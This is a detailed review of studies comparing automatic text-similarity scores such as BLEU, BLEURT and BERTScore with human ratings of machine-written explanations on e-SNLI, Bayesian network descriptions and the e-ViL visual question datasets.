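Camburu and colleagues stopped relying on BLEU after their first network matched the human score but explained only about a third of the items correctly. Results from two networks they trained later are more favorable to BLEU. Both networks write an explanation first and then derive the label from it, and one also has an attention mechanism, which lets it focus on particular words of the input.

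| Source of the explanations | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Network that chooses the label first | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Network that explains first | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Network that explains first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |
| Human annotators | 22.51 | about 90% |

BLEU ranks the three networks correctly, but it scores the human annotators only 0.11 points higher than the worst network. Yet the researchers found an error rate of only 9.62% in a separate sample of 1,000 human explanations. The gap is probably small because a network trained on the references learns their most common phrasings, while each person writes in their own way. BLEU might therefore rank similar networks correctly but fail to compare writers with different habits.

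### A model rated above its references

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained Google's language model T5 to give a reason after its answer whenever the input began with the word "explain". The largest version, with about 11 billion parameters, reached a BLEU of 33.7 on e-SNLI, far above the human score.

Crowdworkers then judged 100 of WT5's explanations and 100 references, with five people rating each one. An explanation counted as correct if most of its raters said it supported the label. By that standard, WT5's explanations were correct 90% of the time and the references 78%. Treating the two samples as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 points for this difference, so WT5's lead is probably real but may be small.

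Narang and colleagues thought WT5's BLEU score more likely came from learning incidental habits of the references than from explaining better than people. Their results on CoS-E, a collection of explanations for common-sense questions, show how bad references can be. For a question about what a girl thought boys had, the answer is "cooties" and the reference explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Raters accepted only 16% of the CoS-E references, compared with 30% of WT5's explanations. Explanations that the researchers wrote themselves for CoS-E had a BLEU score of 0.51 out of 100, about a tenth of WT5's 5.17.

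### Seven systems and the references

In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021), Schuff, Yang and colleagues tested whether outside knowledge improves a system's explanations. They scored eleven systems with BLEU and BLEURT. BLEURT had just tracked ratings better than BLEU in a study of Bayesian networks. Human raters then evaluated seven of the eleven systems.

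| System | How it works | Correct labels | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VANILLA | Network based on BERT | 89.20% | 19.71 | −0.820 |
| COMET | VANILLA plus everyday facts generated by another model | 88.97% | 18.84 | −0.822 |
| CONT | VANILLA plus a knowledge base that helps it link related words | 89.02% | 20.10 | −0.799 |
| COMET+CONT | Both additions | 89.07% | 19.66 | −0.809 |
| GPT-LF | GPT-2, a language model, trained to give the label and then explain it | 89.70% | 26.90 | −0.577 |
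| Filtered ensemble | Several systems vote on the label, and GPT-LF explains the winner | 90.24% | 27.09 | −0.577 |
| WT5 | The 11-billion-parameter model | 92.30% | 29.01 | −0.511 |

The ensemble is "filtered" because a system's vote counts only if another model, given the system's explanation, arrives at the same label.

The scores form two clusters. The four variants of VANILLA score about 19 to 20 on BLEU, and the three systems that write with a large language model score 27 to 29. COMET and WT5 differ the most, by 10.17 points on BLEU and 0.31 on BLEURT.

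WT5's BLEU score of 29.01 is 4.7 points lower than the 33.7 its developers reported, though both scores are for its explanations on e-SNLI. Schuff and colleagues attribute the difference to the program the developers used to calculate BLEU. The difference is almost half the largest gap in the table, so BLEU scores from different research groups are comparable only if the groups calculate them the same way.

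Scores for single explanations can easily come out in the wrong order. In one test pair, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by, and the hypothesis says he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. The reference is 23 words long and begins "a man is either playing the accordion or performs a mime act". COMET's explanation was "the man is either playing the accordion or a mime". It shares four four-word sequences with the reference, and its BLEU against this reference is about 19 out of 100, even after a heavy penalty for brevity. WT5 wrote a clear, grammatical sentence saying that the man can't do both at the same time, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. Such misorderings partly cancel out over the whole test set, where WT5 scores well above COMET.

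### What the raters were asked

Schuff and colleagues chose 100 pairs from the test set. Half needed little outside knowledge, such as pairs that a reader can settle by replacing a word with a synonym. The other half needed more, such as knowing that a girl who reaches up to kiss a cat is showing affection. Two annotators had sorted 250 pairs this way, and the researchers chose only from the 179 on which both annotators agreed.

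Crowdworkers saw each pair with a label and an explanation from one of the seven systems or from the dataset. They answered four questions:

- Is the predicted label correct?
- Does the explanation support the label?
- Is the explanation grammatical?
- Does it include the common-sense knowledge needed to answer?

All the questions were yes-or-no, but the last also let raters answer that no such knowledge was needed. The researchers left those answers out of the analysis. Five people rated each explanation, which makes 500 ratings per condition for each question and 4,000 in all.

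Some people say yes more readily than others, and some pairs are easier to explain. The researchers allowed for this with a mixed model. If p is the probability of a yes, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = system + level of knowledge needed + rater + sentence pair

The terms for the rater and the sentence pair account for differences in raters' leniency and pairs' difficulty, so that neither is mistaken for a difference between systems. For each question, a first test checked whether the ratings depended on the system. Tukey's test then compared every pair of the eight conditions, using a stricter threshold for each of the 28 comparisons to keep the chance of any false positive at 5%.

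| Question | Do ratings depend on the system? | Pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | Not significant (p = 0.072) | None reported |
| Explanation supports the label | Yes (p = 0.001) | 2 of 28 |
| Grammatical | Yes, barely (p = 0.048) | None |
| Includes common sense | Yes (p = 0.004) | None |

The two significant differences both concern whether the explanation supports the label, which the researchers call explanation correctness. On this question, the filtered ensemble differed from VANILLA and from COMET+CONT. WT5 and COMET, which are furthest apart on both scores, did not differ significantly on any question. Schuff and colleagues call this an "alarming disconnect" between automatic scores and human ratings.

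### Do the ratings contradict the scores?

The two significant differences are consistent with the BLEU scores. The discussion by Schuff and colleagues implies that raters preferred the filtered ensemble to both VANILLA and COMET+CONT, and its BLEU score is about 7.4 points higher than either of theirs. Its BLEURT score is also higher, by 0.24 and 0.23 respectively.

Of the 21 pairs among the seven systems, 12 combine a system from the low-scoring cluster with one from the high-scoring cluster. Both significant rating differences are among these 12. The other nine pairs are within a cluster, where the scores predict little difference. This pattern is compatible with a weak positive link between scores and ratings. But it counts against treating the size of a score gap as the size of an improvement, because WT5 should then have stood out more clearly than the ensemble, and it did not.

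A difference can be real without being statistically significant. Suppose that raters say yes to about three quarters of the explanations. With 500 independent ratings per condition, the observed difference between two systems would have to be about 8 percentage points to be significant under Tukey's test, and the true difference would have to be nearly 11 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A true improvement of 5 points, which many developers would welcome, would reach significance only about 11% of the time. These figures are approximate because five ratings of the same explanation are not fully independent.

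Careless raters may have added further noise to the results. Schuff and colleagues recruited 290 crowdworkers and discarded the 31% of responses that took less than five minutes. This filter was sensible, but it could miss careless raters who took longer. If the discarded responses were among the 500 ratings per condition, about 345 remained, and the smallest detectable differences would be about a fifth larger.

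Very similar systems can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Only the filtered ensemble's lead over VANILLA was significant, though GPT-LF had the same BLEURT score and a BLEU score within 0.19 of the ensemble's. GPT-LF also writes the ensemble's explanations, so the two will normally give the same explanation when they choose the same label. The difference in significance therefore doesn't show that the ensemble explains better than GPT-LF, and the same caution applies to WT5.

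To show that two systems are equally good, the researchers would have had to say in advance how large a difference matters and then show that the data rule out a difference that large. They would also have learned more by correlating scores with ratings directly. They released the ratings, so others could still compute this correlation for 700 explanations from the seven systems.

### Supporting a label is not the same as helping a reader

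Even if the scores correlated perfectly with these ratings, they might not measure usefulness. For "explanation correctness", raters judged whether the explanation supported the system's answer. They could truthfully say yes when an explanation supported a wrong answer well, while BLEU would compare that explanation with references written for the right answer. A yes-or-no rating also can't show that one sound explanation is clearer than another.

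None of the questions asked whether the explanation was helpful, and participants did not have to use it for anything. Benefit would have been hard to measure on this task anyway. Most adults can tell without help that a girl kissing a cat is being affectionate, so even an excellent explanation could hardly improve their decisions.

One experiment did compare ratings with usefulness, though the user was a program rather than a person. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) gave explanations from two versions of GPT-2 to a classifier that answered common-sense questions. Three of the researchers had judged the reasoning valid in 28.5% of the first version's explanations and 10.7% of the second's. After training on each version's explanations, the classifier answered 46.0% of the questions correctly with the first version's and 46.8% with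 the second's. The explanations with much better ratings did not make the classifier more accurate, but this is weak evidence about human readers, because a program may benefit from hints that would confuse a person.

### When the references are no better than the systems

The references' ratings also did not differ significantly from any system's, and the references ranked in the lower half on all four questions. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, writes that the references represented a "hypothetical perfect model". A system that reproduced them word for word would get the highest possible BLEU score and, presumably, the same user ratings as the references.

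By Narang and colleagues' figures, if WT5 had copied the reference explanations, its BLEU score would have risen from 33.7 to 100, but the share of its explanations that raters accepted would have fallen from 90% to 78%. This is a serious problem for any score based on similarity to references. Higher scores may accompany better explanations while systems still write clumsily, but once a system writes as well as the annotators, getting closer to their wording can't be expected to improve its explanations.

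The references may really be that weak. Annotators had an incentive to write briefly, and Camburu and colleagues found that they often gave only one of several necessary reasons. The error rate for entailment pairs was almost 20%. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of explanations may also avoid individual annotators' slips, because it learns what annotators usually write.

The raters may also have missed real differences. The references come with the dataset's own labels, which are correct by definition, while the systems got between 8% and 11% of the labels wrong on the full test set. Raters should therefore have marked the references' labels as correct most often, but they did so least often. Some labels are open to dispute, since SNLI's original annotators agreed unanimously on only 58% of them, as Kunz and colleagues point out. But the result also suggests that these ratings were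 imprecise. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that workers on Mechanical Turk, the platform used here, tend to judge a text by its form more than its content.

More careful raters have rated the references more highly. In the study by Kunz and colleagues, the three researchers also judged 200 e-SNLI items. They found valid reasoning in 77% of the references, compared with 67% and 69% of the explanations from the two versions of GPT-2. But their agreement on the references was no better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.06 (like kappa, this is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). They agreed much more on the models' explanations, where alpha was 0.54 or higher.

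In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers compare explanations side by side, which makes small differences easier to see. The crowdworkers first had to pass one test on judging explanations and another on the inference task. On 250 e-SNLI items, they preferred the reference 63.6% of the time and an explanation by the language model GPT-3 24.8% of the time, with the rest tied. The researchers had given GPT-3 only 8 to 24 sample explanations from the dataset. When they replaced these with better ones of their own, the references' lead shrank, to 49.6% against 40.7%.

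On CoS-E, the same change made GPT-3 the winner by 78.9% to 7.2%. Wiegreffe and colleagues had improved the explanations by moving away from the dataset's style, which similarity scores discourage. A developer who chose samples by their BLEU score against the CoS-E references could well have kept the worse ones.

The e-SNLI references therefore seem to be better than the 2021 ratings suggest, at least compared with GPT-2 and an early GPT-3, but they are not good enough to treat as ideal. Schuff and colleagues similarly would keep e-SNLI for training but test systems on purpose-built sets, such as a version of an existing "stress test" with explanations added. The stress test contains pairs that involve difficulties such as numbers, negation or spelling errors, and it reveals weaknesses that don't show up on the ordinary test set. On the numerical pairs, GPT-LF chose the right label only 28.8%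 of the time and CONT 40.3%, although GPT-LF's BLEU score on e-SNLI was almost seven points higher than CONT's.

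## The Bayesian network study: BLEURT ahead of BLEU

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) correlated eleven automatic scores with people's judgments of explanations of Bayesian networks. Its results are the strongest early evidence for BLEURT, and they led Schuff and colleagues to use BLEURT on e-SNLI. BLEURT correlated with people's judgments much more strongly than the standard form of BLEU did, but only slightly more strongly than some simpler forms of BLEU, and all the correlations were modest.

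A Bayesian network is a diagram with probabilities attached, in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node depends on another. In the standard example, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", and a program can use the network to calculate how likely a burglary is once the alarm has gone off.

### From three diagrams to 142 explanations

Clinciu and colleagues recruited 85 people through social media and asked them to describe three such diagrams in their own words. One was the alarm network. Another showed how clouds, rain and a sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet, and the third showed how a harvest and a subsidy affect a product's cost and whether anyone buys it. After removing failed attempts and correcting the spelling, the researchers had 250 explanations, typically about 20 words long.

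Another 56 people then rated five explanations of each diagram. They could see the diagram and a short story that gave it context, such as one about a couple puzzling over the manual for their new alarm. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant its information was) and clarity (how clear its meaning was). This gave 840 ratings of each kind, or between three and four per explanation.

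Raters often disagreed, and the researchers wanted explanations whose quality most people would agree on. They counted a rating of 5 or more as good and anything lower as bad, and dropped an explanation if its numbers of good and bad ratings differed by one or less. An explanation with three ratings was therefore kept only if all three were good or all three were bad. This left 142 explanations: 54 for the alarm, 34 for the wet grass and 54 for the harvest.

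### How far ahead BLEURT was

Clinciu and colleagues took the median rating for each explanation and compared it with the automatic scores using Spearman's coefficient. BLEU-1 counts only single words, BLEU-2 also counts pairs, and BLEU-4 is the usual version. SacreBLEU is a standard program for calculating BLEU.

| Score | Correlation with informativeness | Correlation with clarity |
|---|---|---|
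| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| SacreBLEU | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

BLEURT's lead over BLEU-4 is probably too large to be due to chance, but its lead of 0.06 over BLEU-2 on informativeness could be, unless the two scores rank the explanations almost identically. With 142 explanations, the 95% confidence interval for BLEURT's correlation of 0.39 runs from about 0.24 to 0.52. The paper doesn't mark correlations of 0.23 as significant, although with 142 explanations anything above about 0.17 normally would be. The researchers may have corrected for running many tests, or some calculations may have used fewer explanations, which would make the uncertainty greater.

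BLEU-4 probably did so badly because the texts were short. The paper includes nine sample explanations with their scores, and eight of them have a BLEU-4 of 0 because they share no four-word sequence with the reference. BLEU-4 can hardly rank explanations when most of them score 0. SacreBLEU gives small positive values in such cases, and its correlation with informativeness was more than twice as high. This result is weak evidence about BLEU-4 as a measure of whole systems, because scores computed over a whole test set are rarely zero.

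BLEURT's lead also varied by diagram. Its correlation with informativeness was 0.58 for the harvest and 0.38 for the wet grass, but only 0.25 for the alarm, slightly behind BLEU-1 at 0.27 and a version of ROUGE at 0.29. Clinciu and colleagues write that BERTScore and BLEURT did better than the other scores on all the diagrams, but their own figures for the alarm contradict this. With only 34 to 54 explanations per diagram, such differences could easily be due to chance.

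### Four explanations and their scores

Some of the printed samples show where the scores agreed with the raters:

| Explanation | Informativeness | Clarity | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake." | 7 | 7 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.52 |
| "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" | 2 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "The grass is getting wet." | 1.5 | 7 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
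| "Subsidy and harvest independently affect cost. Cost affects buys." | 6 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.56 |

The alarm explanation got the highest possible ratings but a BLEU-4 score of 0. Its BLEU-1 score was lower than that of the garbled sentence about the harvest, which uses more words from its reference. BLEURT correctly scored the alarm explanation higher.

Of the other two explanations, "The grass is getting wet" is perfectly clear but says almost nothing about the diagram, and BLEURT scored it low. The last one contains the right information, but raters found it hard to follow, and BLEURT scored it slightly higher than the alarm explanation. Two further explanations of the wet grass diagram both had a BLEURT score of 0.65 and an informativeness rating of 7, but raters gave one a 7 for clarity and the other a 3. BLEU-1 scored the less clear one higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.28.

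Clinciu and colleagues suspected from such cases that BLEURT responds more to informativeness than to clarity, but thought they would need a larger study to show it. If they are right, a developer could make explanations less clear without lowering their BLEURT scores.

### Correcting for disagreement between raters

Part of the gap between 0.39 and a perfect correlation comes from the raters. Their agreement on informativeness, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.377. As an illustration, this can stand for the reliability of a single rater. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

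kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three raters, this is 1.131/1.754, or about 0.645. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of that figure, which gives 0.39/0.803, or about 0.49. For clarity, where agreement is 0.319, the same steps raise BLEURT's correlation from 0.34 to about 0.44. BLEU-2's correlation with informativeness rises to 0.41 and BLEU-4's to 0.16, so the order of the scores doesn't change.

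These figures are rough, because the formulas assume averages and Pearson correlations, while the study used medians and rank correlations. But noisy ratings alone are unlikely to explain the modest correlations. BLEURT's corrected correlation would reach 0.70, the lowest value that Reiter counted as usable in his review of BLEU, only if the reliability of the combined ratings were as low as 0.31.

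The ratings for informativeness and clarity correlated with each other at 0.82, far more strongly than any automatic score correlated with either. This is not a fair target for an automatic score, because part of the correlation must come from errors that the two ratings share. If the errors were independent, the ratings' reliabilities of about 0.65 and 0.58 would limit the correlation to about 0.61. Shared errors are to be expected when the same person gives both ratings at the same moment, since a general liking for a text raises both.

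### What the missing explanations would have done

The correction can't undo the removal of contested explanations. If raters saw all 250, the rule removed 108, or 43%. Many of these were presumably middling, where raters are most likely to fall on different sides of the line. The remaining set therefore has a larger share of clearly good and clearly bad texts, which are easier for any score to tell apart.

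If the removal widened the spread of the ratings by a quarter, for example, a correlation of about 0.32 across all the explanations would have come out as 0.39. The true effect might be smaller or larger, but other research suggests that the correlation would rise. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that automatic scores correlated better with human ratings as the researchers required more of the five annotators to agree on an item before keeping it. A developer who scores a new system can't leave out the explanations that readers would disagree about.

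### References that raters had already approved

BLEURT and the other scores all need a reference. Clinciu and colleagues chose theirs from the explanations that raters had given the top rating for both informativeness and clarity, so a high score meant that a text resembled one raters had liked very much. If raters generally liked complete sentences that mentioned every part of the diagram, both the references and the texts that resembled them would have had those features. The e-SNLI references were not selected this way, and raters liked them no better than the systems' explanations.

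Selecting references this way is sensible if the aim is to get the best performance from a score, but it makes the correlations a poor guide to how the same score will perform with ordinary references. In machine translation, Zouhar and Bojar's *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) found that higher-quality references made scores agree better with human judgements of individual segments, and that using up to seven references per segment helped every score they tested. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) ranked 22 translation systems by BLEU, first with the usual references and then with three new sets. All three new sets brought BLEU closer to human judgement, and the best one consisted of paraphrases of the original references.

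The references can also affect which score matches human judgements better. *References Matter* (2025) found that, for summaries, BLEURT with a single reference typically correlated poorly with human judgements and did worse than ROUGE. Adding references improved the correlations for summaries by older systems, but made no difference or lowered them slightly for summaries by large language models.

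### Does the lead hold for machine-written explanations?

People wrote every explanation in the study, and their bad explanations were often obviously bad. One, "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT", had a BLEURT score of 0. Language models' bad explanations tend to be fluent but wrong, as in the invented example that concludes a man is painting a truck because he is leaning over it. The study's participants were also describing a diagram, whereas a system that explains its answer has to give the reason for one particular conclusion.

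Huang, Kwak and An (2022) later came close to repeating the comparison with machine-written text in *Chain of Explanation*. They trained language models to explain why a tweet is hateful when it contains no openly hateful words. They used the same two ratings and the same rule for dropping contested items, which left 68 of 100 explanations. They took their references from an existing dataset instead of choosing them by rating.

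| Score | Correlation with informativeness | Correlation with clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

BLEURT came first again. NUBIA, a neural score absent from the first study, was close behind at 0.48 and 0.35, but BLEURT led BERTScore and both forms of BLEU by more than before. This makes it less likely that its lead over them in the first study depended on human writers or specially chosen references. With 68 explanations, though, the lead over BLEU-1 on informativeness is only borderline statistically significant. The raters also found the task hard. A first group of crowdworkers agreed so little (an alpha of 0.14) that Huang and colleagues replaced them with three research assistants, whose agreement reached 0.35 after the contested items were removed.

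BLEURT does not always agree with human judgements better than other metrics do. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a small study of translations from the ancient Greek of the physician Galen, found that BERTScore correlated with human judgements at 0.75 and BLEURT at only 0.32. The researchers suggest that a metric trained on ratings may lose its advantage on texts unlike its training data. They also warn that such correlations depend heavily on how widely the translations vary in quality, which people are unlikely to know in advance.

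Clinciu later released the *ExpliCA Dataset* (2024), which contains 100 human explanations of causes and effects alongside machine-written versions, with ratings by people and language models. It allows a more direct comparison of the scores for human and machine-written explanations.

### Clear to a rater is not the same as understood

The ratings record what people thought of an explanation, but the study didn't test whether they learned anything from it. For example, the alarm explanation that got two ratings of 7 doesn't mention that once the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm. People often find this pattern hard to grasp. A reader could therefore find the explanation clear and still reason wrongly about the network.

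Other studies of explanations for Bayesian networks have also relied on opinions. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, asked 20 people to interpret four kinds of explanation, and noted that they measured perceived rather than actual understanding. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, showed 124 people a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Most participants agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction, but the only quiz came before they saw the explanation.

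In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested people's understanding. They divided 124 people into four groups, who saw verbal explanations, coloured and animated diagrams, both, or no explanation. All four groups answered the same questions about two small networks. Explanations raised the share of correct answers by between 21 and 51 percentage points on three types of question, including questions about two possible causes of one effect. There was no detectable gain on questions that required people to reason a step beyond the explanation.

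Nyberg and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand and did not score them against references. But Clinciu and colleagues have published their corpus, so researchers could give its explanations to new readers and ask them questions of this kind about the alarm, the grass and the harvest. They could then correlate BLEURT scores with the share of correct answers.

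## The e-ViL study: how far scores track ratings depends on the questions

*e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic scores with ratings of 3,566 machine-written explanations, far more than the e-SNLI or Bayesian network studies had. It used three sets of questions about pictures. BLEU tracked the ratings moderately well on one set and hardly at all on another.

### Four models and three sets of questions

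The first dataset, VQA-X, comes from *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) and has questions about everyday photographs, such as which sport people are playing. The second, e-SNLI-VE, replaces the premise of each e-SNLI pair with the photograph it described, so the system has to decide whether the other sentence is true of the picture. The third, VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning), has multiple-choice questions about the motives, jobs or plans of people in film scenes, with four answers per question.

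Four models answered the questions and explained their answers. PJ-X and FME are the older two. RVT and e-UG both write their explanations with GPT-2, and e-UG also gives GPT-2 the output of UNITER, a network trained on images and text together.

For each model and dataset, Kayser and colleagues drew 300 questions that the model had answered correctly. Three crowdworkers rated each explanation. They first answered the question themselves, which showed whether they had understood it, and then said whether the explanation justified the answer. According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), "yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training* (Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022), which later reused the method, reports that workers could submit their ratings only if they had answered at least 80% of the questions correctly.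 These checks are stricter than the five-minute minimum in the e-SNLI study, and the four-point scale let workers rate an explanation as partly adequate.

### Correlations from 0.37 down to almost nothing

Across all the explanations, every score had a low Spearman correlation with the ratings. METEOR, which the earlier studies of explanations emphasized less, measures overlap but also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches.

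| Score | Correlation with ratings, all datasets |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 |
| METEOR | 0.288 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 |

Even these figures may overstate how well the scores track ratings. VQA-X explanations had higher average ratings than those from the other two datasets, and much higher BLEU and BERTScore values. Some of a score's correlation with ratings in the combined data can therefore come from this difference between datasets, which doesn't help a developer who works with one kind of question.

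BLEU-4's correlation with human ratings was 0.373 on VQA-X and 0.038 on VCR, where it was not statistically significant. With roughly 1,200 explanations per dataset, the 95% confidence interval for VCR runs from about −0.02 to 0.10, which rules out even a modest correlation.

Noisier ratings can't explain the lower correlation on VCR either. Film scenes are harder to interpret than photographs of tennis players, so raters may well have disagreed more about them. But by Spearman's correction for attenuation, noise alone could reduce a correlation of 0.373 to 0.038 only if the VCR ratings were about a hundredth as reliable as the VQA-X ratings, since (0.038/0.373)² is about 0.01.

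### Many good explanations and few references

Kayser and colleagues think this is because harder questions can have many different good explanations. They give the example of a smiling girl. Suppose a system says that she is happy. One person might explain this by her smile, and another by the present she has just unwrapped. Both are right, but a score that compares the two explanations will be low.

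Explanations that Plüster and colleagues print from their own model, OFA-X, show the same thing. For a VQA-X question about which sport is being played, OFA-X answered tennis "because the player is holding a tennis racket", and the reference explanation was that the man is on a tennis court holding a tennis racket. Raters gave both full marks. This answer has few natural justifications, and most of them mention the racket.

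One VCR question asks whether a person came outside in a hurry. The answer is yes, and the reference explanation is that everyone behind this person is dressed for cold weather and this person isn't. OFA-X's explanation was that the person "is running away from a large open door". The two explanations have almost no words in common, yet raters scored OFA-X's at 0.80 and the reference at 0.60. In another scene, someone wants to listen to music. The reference explanation is that they are touching a stereo, and OFA-X's was that they are reaching for a bottle. These explanations also have little overlap, but OFA-X's is bad, and raters scored it at 0.20. On questions like these, low overlap with the reference may mean either that an explanation is wrong or that it gives a different good reason.

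*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) reports a similar result for common-sense questions in plain text. Human judges approved a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores. BERTScore reduced this problem but didn't remove it, as one would expect, because explanations can differ in the reasons they give, such as a present or a smile, and not just in wording. Both metrics matched human ratings of grammar well, but clearly differed from human ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise.

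The datasets also differ in how many reference explanations they supply. *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 3.07 per VQA-X test question, whereas VCR has one. A good explanation is therefore more likely to resemble a reference on VQA-X. This fits the idea that a question can have many good explanations, but it also suggests that part of the gap between the datasets comes from how they were built and might shrink if VCR had more references.

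How much it would shrink is hard to say. In machine translation, *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) found that adding varied paraphrases of the references improved BLEU's correlation with human judgment only slightly and inconsistently. But paraphrases restate the same content, while an independent annotator might give a different reason. A simple check would be to score the VQA-X explanations against only one of their references and see how far the correlation of 0.373 falls.

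Listing every good explanation is feasible only in a very restricted world. Salewski and colleagues tried something close to this with computer-generated pictures of boxes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors, two sizes and two materials. A program identified which objects mattered to each question and filled in sentence templates, varying synonyms and the order of objects to produce up to ten explanations per question. Nobody has a list of everything relevant in a film scene, and people will disagree about what belongs on it.

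Results also vary between datasets for other kinds of explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested seven scores for counterfactual explanations, which say what change to the input would have changed the system's answer. Across all its datasets, only one score correlated significantly with overall human ratings, at 0.307, and the other correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1. No score or combination of scores worked reliably across datasets. These scores don't compare texts with references, so a shortage of references can't be the only reason that results vary between datasets.

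### BLEURT loses its lead

BLEURT ranked first in the Bayesian network study, narrowly ahead of BERTScore. In the e-ViL study, it ranked behind BERTScore and METEOR overall, and came first only on e-SNLI-VE, with a correlation of 0.208. Its overall correlation was 0.045 lower than BERTScore's, which is probably a real difference given the sample size. The gap between BERTScore and METEOR is negligible.

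BLEURT may have done relatively well on e-SNLI-VE because its training covered entailment and contradiction, the subject of most e-SNLI explanations, but this is speculation. Although its correlation of 0.208 was the highest on that dataset, it is still weak.

*BEAMetrics* (2021) compared scores across many text-generation tasks and reported that BLEURT did surprisingly well outside translation. But its lead on judgments of correctness was tiny, with an average correlation of about 0.143, compared with 0.142 for METEOR and 0.120 for BLEU. BLEURT led clearly in the later study of hateful tweets, and the two results together make it a reasonable score to try on a new kind of explanation. A developer would still need some ratings from the new task to find out whether it beats simpler scores there.

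### Do the scores rank the four models correctly?

A developer who only wants to pick the best model may not mind that scores correlate only weakly with ratings of single explanations. The appendix to *e-ViL* gives the four models' average scores, except on BLEURT. The models are listed below in order of human rating, with all figures multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Model | Human rating | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
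|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | e-UG | 71.5 | 23.2 | 87.0 |
| VQA-X | RVT | 67.1 | 17.4 | 85.7 |
| VQA-X | PJ-X | 65.4 | 22.7 | 84.6 |
| VQA-X | FME | 63.2 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| e-SNLI-VE | e-UG | 68.9 | 9.6 | 81.7 |
| e-SNLI-VE | PJ-X | 59.6 | 7.3 | 79.1 |
| e-SNLI-VE | RVT | 59.4 | 9.6 | 81.1 |
| e-SNLI-VE | FME | 58.5 | 8.2 | 79.7 |
| VCR | e-UG | 65.1 | 4.3 | 79.0 |
| VCR | RVT | 61.8 | 3.8 | 78.9 |
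| VCR | FME | 58.5 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
| VCR | PJ-X | 52.7 | 3.4 | 78.4 |

Raters preferred e-UG on all three datasets. e-UG also has the highest BERTScore on VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, but FME has the highest on VCR. Each dataset has six pairs of models, and BERTScore orders 13 of the 18 pairs as the raters did. Three of the five errors involve models whose ratings differ by 2.2 points or less, which could easily be due to chance. The other two are on VCR, where FME has a higher BERTScore than models rated 3.3 and 6.6 points above it.

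BLEU-4 ranks 10 pairs of models in the same order as the raters and 7 in the opposite order, with one tie, which is little better than chance. Its worst error is on VQA-X, the dataset where it tracked ratings of single explanations best. It ranks RVT last there, more than five points behind the other models, although raters placed RVT second. RVT may phrase its explanations less like the annotators do, and averaging scores over many explanations doesn't remove that bias.

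Four models are too few to show that BERTScore ranks models well, though the results do show that BLEU-4 can rank them badly. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a score unrelated to quality would match the raters' exact order one time in 24. One time in six, it would swap at most one pair of neighboring models, which is at least as good as BERTScore's result on VQA-X. The three datasets don't provide twelve independent tests, because the same four models appear in each.

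The follow-up by Plüster and colleagues adds a few more comparisons. They trained several versions of OFA-X and, because BERTScore had come out best in *e-ViL*, used it to choose which version to show to raters. On VCR, they also had raters judge two versions that this rule would have rejected:

| Version of OFA-X on VCR | BERTScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, trained on VCR | 79.8 | 68.9 |
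| Huge model, trained on VCR | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| Large model, trained on all three datasets | 79.3 | 77.3 |

On VCR, the version with the highest BERTScore had by far the lowest rating. On VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, BERTScore ranked the two rated versions in the same order as the raters did. VCR was also the dataset where the score failed in the original study.

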